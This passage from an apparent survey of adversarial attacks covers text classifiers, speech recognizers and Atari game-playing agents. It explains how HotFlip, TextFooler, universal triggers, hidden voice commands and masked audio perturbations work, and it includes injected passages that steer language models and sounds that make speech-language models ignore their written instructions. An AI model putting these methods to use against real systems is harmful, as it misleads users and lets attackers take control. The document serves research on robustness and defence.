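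Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed that the gradient can still guide the search when the changes are discrete. They attacked a network that reads text character by character. It represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that is present and a 0 for all the others. Nobody can type something that is nine-tenths "d" and one-tenth "P", but the gradient still gives the rate at which the error would rise along each entry. Replacing character a with character b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the error is therefore

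∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. HotFlip then tries combinations of the most promising swaps.

One news report described a South African township celebrating its centenary in a "mood of optimism". The classifier correctly filed it under world news with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier filed it under science and technology with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier misfile more than 90% of the reports with at least 90% confidence. To cause mistakes with at least 50% confidence, it had to change 4.18% of the characters on average. People who sorted the same kinds of text had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions. Training the classifier on HotFlip's examples lowered the attack's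 success rate from 98% to 69% when it could only replace characters. The training also made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary reports.

The typos work because a small change in spelling can move a word's internal representation a long way. In this network, the nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral". Fooling a model by swapping whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to closely match the original in meaning and be the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

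Later attacks that swapped whole words had far higher reported success rates, under less strict requirements. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the better ones and makes further random changes. Their attacker had black-box access, so it could query the model and see its confidence but not its weights. To change a word, the algorithm finds its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted embeddings. A separate language model keeps the four that best fit the context, and the algorithm picks the one that most raises the wrong label's score. In a film review that included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot", it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes. The classifier's label changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60%.

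This attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Its success rate was 70% on SNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The SNLI sentences that the attacker could alter average only nine words, so there is less to change. Twenty volunteers labelled the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

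Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, needs far fewer queries. One of the film reviews they attacked includes the sentence: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier starts out 95% sure that the review is negative, and that this falls to 70% without "contrived", 85% without "totally" and 94% without "characters". TextFooler would then start with "contrived". It collects up to 50 near-synonyms, removes those that are a different part of speech and tries the rest in the sentence. Another network scores how similar each new sentence is to the original, and TextFooler discards those that score too low. If one of the remaining words changes the label, the search ends. Otherwise TextFooler keeps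 the word that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the word with the next-largest drop. In this sentence, it changed "impossibly contrived situations" to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "totally estranged" to "fully estranged". The classifier then labelled the review positive, although it is plainly still hostile.

TextFooler worked on models with different designs. On full-length film reviews, it lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 89.2% to 0.0%, and that of a recurrent network, which reads words in order, from 89.8% to 0.3%. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words. BERT is a large transformer that Google pretrained on a large amount of text, and it contains no convolution. If the altered texts are fair tests, these results seem to be strong evidence against the view that the weakness is specific to vision because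 it comes from convolution.

However, the attacks did not transfer well between models. When film reviews were altered to fool one of the three models, the other two still labeled them correctly 75% to 90% of the time. On SNLI, they were correct 49% to 68% of the time. Most of the altered reviews therefore exploited weaknesses specific to one model.

### Triggers that work on any input

TextFooler has to build a new attack for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short phrases that would work on any text. They started with a phrase such as "the the the", placed it in front of each input in a batch, and used HotFlip's estimate, averaged over the batch, to choose better words. They repeated this until the phrase stopped improving.

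The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" to make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative. Putting these words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express a sentiment, so this was more than a "good word" attack using insults. They also built one-word triggers for SNLI using two models and found that they transferred to a third. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second, putting "nobody" at the start of the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%.

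A reader could reasonably take "nobody" as a negation, which would partly justify the model's answer of "contradiction", but "championship" is not a negation and still lowered the same model's accuracy to 0.8%. Wallace and colleagues traced these triggers to the training data. Some words occur in SNLI much more often with one label than with the others, and "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with "contradiction". An attacker could therefore find triggers without access to the model. When the researchers chose words only by how strongly the data associated them with "contradiction", "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on implied sentences from 89.5% to 1.5%.

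Triggers for SQuAD exposed a similar shortcut. The researchers added a phrase containing an answer of their choice, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", and BiDAF gave exactly that answer to almost half of these questions. When they cut each question down to just "where", "when" or "who", the success rate rose to 100%. The model was selecting a place, a date or a person in a suitable context, and much of the question made little difference.

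The SNLI result is among the clearest evidence for the broad reading, because the researchers identified what the model had learned instead of the task and traced it to the data. The model's score of over 86% on the standard test did not reveal the problem, even if the data set was badly made, as a defender of the narrow reading can argue.

### Did the altered texts mean the same?

The main objection to word swaps is that many of them changed the meaning of the text, so the classifier may have been right to change its label. Morris and colleagues found many such swaps in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues and in TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues. One review praised three men for delivering a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed these words to "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

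Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They regarded 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People who saw a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

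Human evaluations in the original studies of both attacks had given more reassuring results. Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains much of the difference. Earlier researchers often asked people whether two texts were similar, and people may say yes because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search procedure. This version includes a grammar checker and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences. They chose these thresholds by finding where people began to agree that the meaning was the same. They attacked BERT throughout.

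| Data set | Success of TextFooler | Success of stricter version | Meaning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| MR film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MultiNLI (like SNLI, with more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The similarity thresholds caused nearly all of the fall. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate on the IMDB reviews only from 13.9% to 15.0%, while removing the limit on how much a new word may differ from the old one raised it to 87.1%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were even more critical in *BERT is Robust!*, judging that 96% to 99% of the altered texts from four attacks on BERT did not preserve the meaning. They also brought the success rates below 5% by adding similar examples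 to the training data and post-processing the text.

These critics may ask for more than an adversarial example needs, because an altered review can lose part of its meaning and still be obviously negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews that nine attacks had altered. They correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to guessing, so many of those attacks' successes are not failures of the classifier. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which did not differ significantly from the originals. Across all nine attacks, people suspected tampering in 60.3% of the altered texts, which matters if the attacker also has to get past a human reader.

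TextFooler's results on reviews are therefore more reliable than the ratings for meaning suggest. Its results on SNLI are less reliable because SNLI's labels depend on exact meaning, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the premise that a kid in a red hat is running implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is, so an attacker who changes "kid" to "girl" also changes the correct label.

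The stricter attack still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts that it had classified correctly. In one case, the classifier labelled advice to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". A longer search would probably not have found many more successful attacks. On the film-review sentences, the genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries under the same limits, but raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%. BERT was fairly robust to this kind of attack, which uses synonyms that people accept.

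The objection is much weaker against the other attacks. Jia and Liang's added sentence didn't have to mean the same as an old one, and they showed that it hardly misled people. HotFlip's typos leave a text readable. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded attacks on single characters from their study because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them. But *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) cites work by Belinkov and Bisk in which misspellings disrupted translation systems even when they had a spelling checker.

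These results weaken the input version of the narrow reading, because one added sentence or a few characters were enough to fool a text model, without shifting thousands of values at once. Synonym swaps still give it some support. Most of their effect disappeared when the swaps had to be ones that people accept as harmless, a difficulty the attack on pictures had never faced.

### Larger models and the position in 2026

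All of these models were small by later standards. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more robust, as the simplest version of the capability explanation would predict. They built classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their strongest attack had access to the weights and used the gradient to choose a short string of characters to add to the end of a text. This left the original text intact, and Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand to make sure that the correct label hadn't changed.

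Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words is longer, size made no difference. This would have been hard to predict from accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the smallest and largest spam classifiers in both families were right at least 98% of the time.

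Adversarial training had a much larger effect than model size. Five rounds of it reduced the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The large models needed fewer examples than the small ones to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computation. They also kept most of their robustness against a new attack that moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, while the small models lost more of theirs. No model reliably withstood an attack that put the string at the beginning. Jia and Liang's retrained model had also failed when they moved the added sentence to the beginning.

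Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders might come out ahead with large enough models if the trend continues beyond the sizes studied. The result fits Christiano's more careful form of the capability version, in which robustness takes both capacity and adversarial training, better than it fits the idea that capable models become robust by themselves.

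Attacks on text classifiers continued to succeed in 2025 and 2026, but some of the reported successes are more convincing than others. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic algorithm that reduced one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% under an older attack. But the algorithm changed nearly twice as many words and set no minimum for similarity, so Morris and colleagues' objection fully applies. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks that use language models to rewrite text, and reports that natural-sounding rewrites worked against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B and transferred to other models.

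*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) tested detectors on articles that a language model had rewritten in a more positive or negative tone. Every detector was vulnerable, but the most robust one, built on Llama-3.1-8B, lost only 4 to 5 points. The problem extends beyond classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reviews similar attacks on search systems and on language models that grade text. Attackers have also repeatedly got past the safeguards of chat models.

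A newer model can be easier to attack than an older one. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports results for five language models that judged whether texts were positive or negative, with and without an added passage meant to steer the verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%. GPT-5, a later model from the same company, was the most accurate of the five on the original texts, at 93.0%, and the least accurate under attack, at 47.5%. Perhaps a model that follows instructions more closely also follows those an attacker has put into the text. The scores alone cannot confirm this. If it is the cause, the failure has more to do with whose instructions the model follows than with how well it reads.

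## Speech recognition: recordings that people and machines hear differently

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text, and phones and home assistants act on that text. An attacker who controls the transcript can switch a phone to airplane mode or make it open a malicious web page. Some adversarial recordings sound like noise to people, but a recognizer transcribes them as commands. Others sound like an ordinary sentence, but the recognizer transcribes a different one.

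### Hidden voice commands

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) built commands that phones obey and people mostly can't understand. Their first method exploits a step that almost all recognizers used at the time, the mel-frequency cepstral (MFC) transform. The recognizer cuts a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds, and the transform reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe its dominant frequencies. This discards details that people may rely on. The attacker runs a spoken command through the transform and turns the numbers back into sound, which adds noise, then adjusts four settings of the transform until people can't make out the command but the phone still accepts it. The attacker only needs to see the recognizer's transcripts, which is gray-box access, although the paper calls it black-box.

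The researchers played the commands from about three metres away to an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's recognizer, with background noise in the room. The phones recognized 85% of the normal commands and 60% of the garbled ones. People who earned a bonus for each correct transcription understood 81% of the normal commands and 41% of the garbled ones. The results varied a lot between commands: the phones recognized the garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people understood it 22% of the time. However, 94% of people understood the garbled "call 911", which the researchers had wrongly judged unintelligible.

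Their second method was a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer without a neural network. Sphinx uses one statistical model to estimate which speech sound each frame belongs to and another to assemble the sounds into words. The attackers used both models' parameters to build commands from scratch, with about four frames for each speech sound instead of the dozen or so in normal speech. The number of frames makes little difference to Sphinx, but people find such fast speech very hard to follow. To make a command work through a loudspeaker, the attackers played and recorded candidates while searching for one that worked, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognized it in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away. People made 377 attempts to transcribe the attack commands, and one had the right meaning.

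The attack on the phones is little evidence that the weakness extends beyond vision, because it exploited a transform engineers had designed by hand, not something the recognizer had learned. Both attacks also produced strange noises that might alert people nearby. Carlini and colleagues trained a detector that identified their attacks with 99.8% accuracy, but an attacker who knows about a detector can often adapt to it.

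### How DeepSpeech turns a waveform into text

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried an attack more like those on pictures. They tried to change an existing recording so slightly that people would hardly notice, while making a recognizer transcribe it as any sentence they chose. They had white-box access to the recognizer, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which was one of the best neural speech recognizers of the time.

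DeepSpeech receives each second of sound as 16,000 whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. The MFC transform turns them into 50 frames. A recurrent network then reads the frames in order, carrying information from one to the next. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. To turn a sequence of these characters into text, the program merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Without the blanks between them, the two b's would be merged.

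Many sequences produce the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. Suppose that a very short recording has three frames and the network gives these invented probabilities:

| Character | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five sequences produce the word "no": "n n o", "n o o", "n – o", "– n o" and "n o –". The probability of "n – o" is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the five together have a probability of 0.519. The error for a recording x and a phrase t is the negative logarithm of this sum,

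ℓ(x, t) = −ln P(t | x),

which is 0.66 here and would be 0 if the network were certain of "no". This error is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. It scores a whole phrase without anyone having to specify which frame contains which letter.

Engineers train DeepSpeech to lower this loss for the correct transcript. The attacker adjusts the recording to lower the loss for a false transcript, much as Szegedy and colleagues had adjusted pictures. Szegedy and colleagues needed only one wrong label, but an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every character right.

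### Trading loudness against success

Carlini and Wagner measured the change δ by comparing its largest value with the largest value in the recording, in decibels:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|).

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the change peaks at 282, the ratio is 0.0282, its logarithm is −1.55, and the distortion is −31 dB. At −20 dB, the change peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB, it peaks at a hundredth.

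The attacker then looks for the δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

The first term keeps the change small overall, and the second brings the transcript closer to the target phrase t. The constant c sets the balance between them, and τ limits the loudest part of the change. The attacker starts with a high τ, lowers it whenever the search finds a change that works, and stops when the search fails. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient through the network and the MFC transform back to the individual samples of the recording. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

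Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of people speaking and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. Their attack produced the exact transcript they had chosen every time. The average distortion was −31 dB, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room, and 95% of the values were between −15 and −45 dB. At −15 dB the change is not especially quiet, since its peak is 18% of the recording's peak.

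The paper describes the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. This figure probably refers to power, since a change at −31 dB has about 1/1,260 of the original's power if the waveforms of the change and the original have similar shapes. It does not measure how similar the recordings sound.

The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with an average distortion of −20 dB. Making it transcribe speech as silence was easier and required distortion below −45 dB. A refined loss, which stops optimizing characters that are already right, reduced the average distortion for ordinary sentences to −38 dB. But these attacks worked reliably only when DeepSpeech took the most likely character in each frame, rather than searching for the most likely phrase.

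None of the attacks survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Even random noise too weak to affect the transcripts of normal recordings spoiled the false transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make their attacks withstand such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, and withstand MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more.

They also found that the linear argument explains less here than it does for pictures. The fast gradient sign method could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. Moving in the direction it computes lowered the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off well above the point where the transcript changes to the target. They attribute this to the MFC transform and the many recurrent steps, which make the output far from linear in the input. The longer search still found an adversarial example every time,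 so the weakness does not depend on near-linearity.

### Hiding the change beneath louder sounds

People could hear most of these changes if they listened for them. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid them by using an effect called frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short stretch of a recording, they calculated a masking threshold θ(k), the loudest sound that someone could add at frequency k without people hearing it. If p(k) is the loudness of the attacker's change at that frequency, the penalty is

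max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

averaged over all frequencies. If the threshold is 40 dB, a change of 46 dB costs 6 and a change of 35 dB costs nothing. The attacker can therefore add quite loud sounds wherever the original recording covers them.

The search first finds a small change that produces the false transcript, as Carlini and Wagner did. It then removes the limit on the change's peak and lowers the masking penalty. It increases the penalty's weight as long as the attack still works and reduces it when the attack fails.

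Qin and colleagues tested this on Lingvo, an accurate recognizer with both convolutional and recurrent layers. All 1,000 of their attacks produced exactly the chosen sentence. When asked, listeners reported background noise in 19% of the original recordings, 23% of the new attacks and 66% of attacks made with the older method. When listeners compared each altered recording with its original, they judged the two identical 76% of the time for the new attacks and 24% for the older ones. They judged even two copies of the same recording identical only 85% of the time. When they had to pick the more natural of two recordings, they chose the original over the new attack 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes in the new attacks were therefore very hard to hear, but not inaudible.

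Qin and colleagues prepared attacks for playback by simulating the echoes of rooms with different sizes and different loudspeaker and microphone positions. They optimized each attack over many simulated rooms and tested it in 100 others. Attacks built without this step never succeeded in the test rooms, while those built with it succeeded 63% of the time. Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%, and people heard noise in 83% of the resulting recordings, compared with 6% of the originals in that test. The researchers did not get the attack to work fully in a real room.

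Other researchers made similar progress against hybrid recognizers, which combine a neural network with the older kind of statistical model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used a model of hearing like the one in MP3 encoders to hide their changes to the audio. *Imperio* (2019) describes attacks that fooled a hybrid recognizer through real loudspeakers in different rooms, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. So attackers could overcome the practical difficulty of playback through the air, at least for some systems.

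### How independent of vision the speech attacks are

Defenders of the input version can accept nearly all of this if they widen their claim from pictures to dense signals, because the attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo could slightly change each of the 16,000 values in a second of sound.

The version of the claim that blames architecture holds up less well, because DeepSpeech is a recurrent network that reads a sequence of sound frames and wasn't designed for pictures. Sphinx also counts against the looser version, which blames deep learning, because it has no neural network. But it is a less direct counterexample, since the attackers built new noises instead of making small changes to ordinary recordings.

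### Attacks that did not transfer

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer from one model to another. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether attacks on speech recognition do too. They trained nine DeepSpeech models with the same data and settings, varying only the random starting weights. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to build 17,243 adversarial recordings with targets such as "open the door", and played each to the models it had not been built to fool. None of these models transcribed any recording as its target sentence, and the target was never among their ten most likely transcripts.

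The researchers then trained more models with the same starting weights, so that only tiny irregularities in the graphics cards' calculations could make them differ. Again, no attack transferred. They got the same result with about 240,000 recordings from a second attack method, which they chose because it makes the first model more confident in the false transcript. Some attacks did transfer, but only when the target transcript was very close to the correct one. If a model's second choice for "Mary had a little lamb" was "Mary belittled a lamb", for example, the attacker aimed for that. These attacks transferred 6.5% of the time when the change to the recording was quiet and 40% when it was louder.

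All of the models were vulnerable to attacks built for them, so they shared the weakness. The attacks failed on near-copies of their target models, which seems to be evidence against the broad reading. Such attacks probably exploit an accident of one training run rather than a general mistake about speech. But the test was much stricter than most transfer tests on pictures, which count any wrong label as a success. The second model had to make the same series of mistakes and produce exactly the same sentence.

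A follow-up study supports this explanation. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed parts of DeepSpeech, but no attacks transferred whatever they changed. They therefore built much smaller recognizers for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies of each design and tested the attacks built against each copy on the others.

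| Change to the small recognizer | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the MFC transform | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, not a character for each frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits replace the recordings | 19% |

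Transferred attacks nearly always succeeded against the recognizer that gives a single label, as an image classifier does. Attacks on pictures transferred less well than attacks on sounds when both went through the same speech system, though this comparison is rather artificial because the researchers had to unroll each picture into a single line of pixels and treat it as a waveform. Still, the results suggest that the difference between speech and vision depends more on the model's output than on its input. Architecture may also matter. Replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one more than doubled transfer, so convolution may make attacks easier to reuse, although recognizers without it are also vulnerable.

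### Transfer between newer recognizers

Whether an attack transfers from one recognizer to another turned out to depend on how engineers train them. Many newer recognizers go through self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording, before they learn to transcribe. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) built attacks on 85 recordings using two recognizers of this kind, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and a third to decide when to stop the search. They then tried the attacks on twelve other models.

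Six of the twelve models transcribed between 50% and 81% of the words in the attacker's target. All six had been pretrained on the same kind of data as the models used to build the attacks. Two others, pretrained on different data, reached about 20%. The four without self-supervised pretraining stayed below 8%, much as the earlier results would suggest. When Olivier and colleagues trained otherwise similar Wav2Vec2 models with and without pretraining, the attacks again transferred only between the pretrained ones. They think pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features. If so, these attacks exploit features the models share, which fits the broad reading better than the DeepSpeech results did.

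The four resistant models also made many mistakes, although not the ones the attacker wanted. Such mistakes are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Without the attack, three of the models had rates of 2% to 4% and the fourth had a rate of 22%. The transferred attacks raised these rates to between 63% and 91%. So even in 2022, an attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript had a good chance of succeeding.

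Such attacks are a practical problem for companies that adapt a public model and keep the result private. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues discussed the only optimization-based attack then known to have transferred between speech systems, from the open-source recognizer Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek. They guessed that it transferred because iFlytek was using an adapted version of the same model. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues tested this idea in *TransferBreaker* (2026) by adapting four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker could see only the public model and never sent anything to the private one. Attacks with at most about 1/500 of the power of the speech raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attacks still worked when the private model had trained on up to 1,000 additional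 hours of speech.

Their defence trains the private model on attacks built against the public one, because a real attacker would use those. Combined with two other measures, it reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%. One of those measures is meant to counter attackers who know about the defence and build their attacks using a substitute model trained with a similar defence.

Transfer between models with less in common is still difficult. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that most existing attacks built on a small Whisper model had little effect on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The paper's own attack raised the word error rate to 75% in one test, while people who transcribed the altered recordings had an error rate of only 5.5%. Human transcription is a better check than a limit on the loudness of the changes, because it directly tests whether people can still understand the words.

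### Whisper and speech language models

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a good test of the capability version. This transformer was trained on up to 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and handles noise and unfamiliar recordings unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared it with a transformer from the SpeechBrain project trained on far less speech. The table gives word error rates on clearly read English. The random noise was as powerful as the speech, while the adversarial noise had about 1/3,000 of that power.

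| Model | Weights | No added noise | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |

Whisper small had more training data than the SpeechBrain model, which made it much better at handling random noise but no better at handling adversarial noise. Larger models did better under attack, with the largest making less than half as many errors as the smallest. Even so, the faint adversarial noise caused more errors in Whisper large than random noise thousands of times as powerful.

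Olivier and Raj also made Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked on 53% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the model, though they used only 17 recordings and the larger multilingual models required louder changes. Another attack made Whisper misidentify the language being spoken. In Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data, this raised the word error rate above 100%. Adding random noise to every recording before transcription reduced one model's error rate under attack from 90% to 36%, but raised its error rate on ordinary recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%.

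These attacks need a new calculation for each recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for one sound that would work on any speech, much as Wallace and colleagues had looked for trigger phrases that would work on any text. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker, so they searched for a 0.64-second sound that would make it produce this marker first and transcribe nothing. They trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and put it in front of recordings not used in the search. Each sound made its model transcribe nothing for more than 97% of these recordings, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The trained sounds often worked on other collections of speech too, and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

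The sound is quieter than normal speech and probably resembles a short burst of static, so people may hear it but have no reason to misunderstand the speech that follows. The attacker does not alter that speech, which weakens the part of the input version that requires a change to the whole signal. However, the attacker can still freely choose all 10,240 values in the added sound.

Newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model, so users can ask for a translation or a description of the speaker as well as a transcript. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these systems, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, by adding sounds before the speech. Some sounds silenced the model, and others made it perform a different task from the one in its written instructions. The researchers also trained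 sounds to silence the model only when the speaker was of a particular gender or spoke a particular language. They needed the models' weights to find the sounds, but not to use them.

Both systems were harder to silence than Whisper, as expected under the capability version. A 0.64-second sound was too short to work, but a 3.2-second one silenced Qwen2-Audio almost every time. It also silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when that model chose the most likely next word at each step. When Granite-Speech instead compared several possible transcripts before choosing one, the rate fell to 46%, and doubling the sound's length raised it to 81%.

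## Atari players: small changes to the screen

When a program plays a video game, each move changes what appears on the screen afterwards, so one mistake can affect later inputs. An image classifier or a speech recognizer handles each input separately, so its mistakes don't have this effect. Game-playing programs usually learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries different actions without being told the correct move for each situation, and it receives a numerical reward, such as points in the game. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers call such a program an agent. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

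### Attacking a policy without correct labels

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether the fast gradient sign method, developed for image classifiers, also works on policies. They attacked players of four Atari 2600 games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), each trained with one of three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward to expect after each action, called the action's Q-value, and picks the action with the highest value. The other two algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), train a network to give each action a probability.

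All the players used the same network design, with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. Its input was the last four frames of the game in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1.

The method needs a correct label, but a frame of Pong has none. Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy plays well and treated its own preferred action a* as correct. The error is then

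J = −ln π(a* | x),

where π(a* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to a* when it sees the frames x. The attack makes the policy less inclined to do what it would otherwise have done. This only makes sense against a competent player, since talking a bad player out of its preferred move might help it.

Attacking DQN takes an extra step because DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack using probabilities proportional to e^Q, while the player still picked the highest Q-value. For example, if the Q-values for up, stay and down are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the probabilities are 41%, 34% and 25%, and the attacker can calculate which pixel changes would lower the probability of up.

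### A missed ball in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Huang and colleagues show two attacks that each make a DQN player lose a point. In the first, the attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount. In the second, the attacker makes large changes to a few pixels, and the most damaging changes draw a false ball below the real one. According to *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, the player should have moved down in the first attack but stayed where it was, and should have moved up in the second but moved down.

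The second attack instead limits the sum of all the changes to ε times the number of inputs. Four frames contain 28,224 values, so an ε of 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

In many cases, changing every pixel by 0.001 cut the player's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in 8-bit form would undo the attack. For the same ε, large changes to a few pixels did the most damage. All three algorithms produced vulnerable players, but those trained with DQN were easier to fool, especially by changes to every pixel in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison used at most three players for each game and algorithm.

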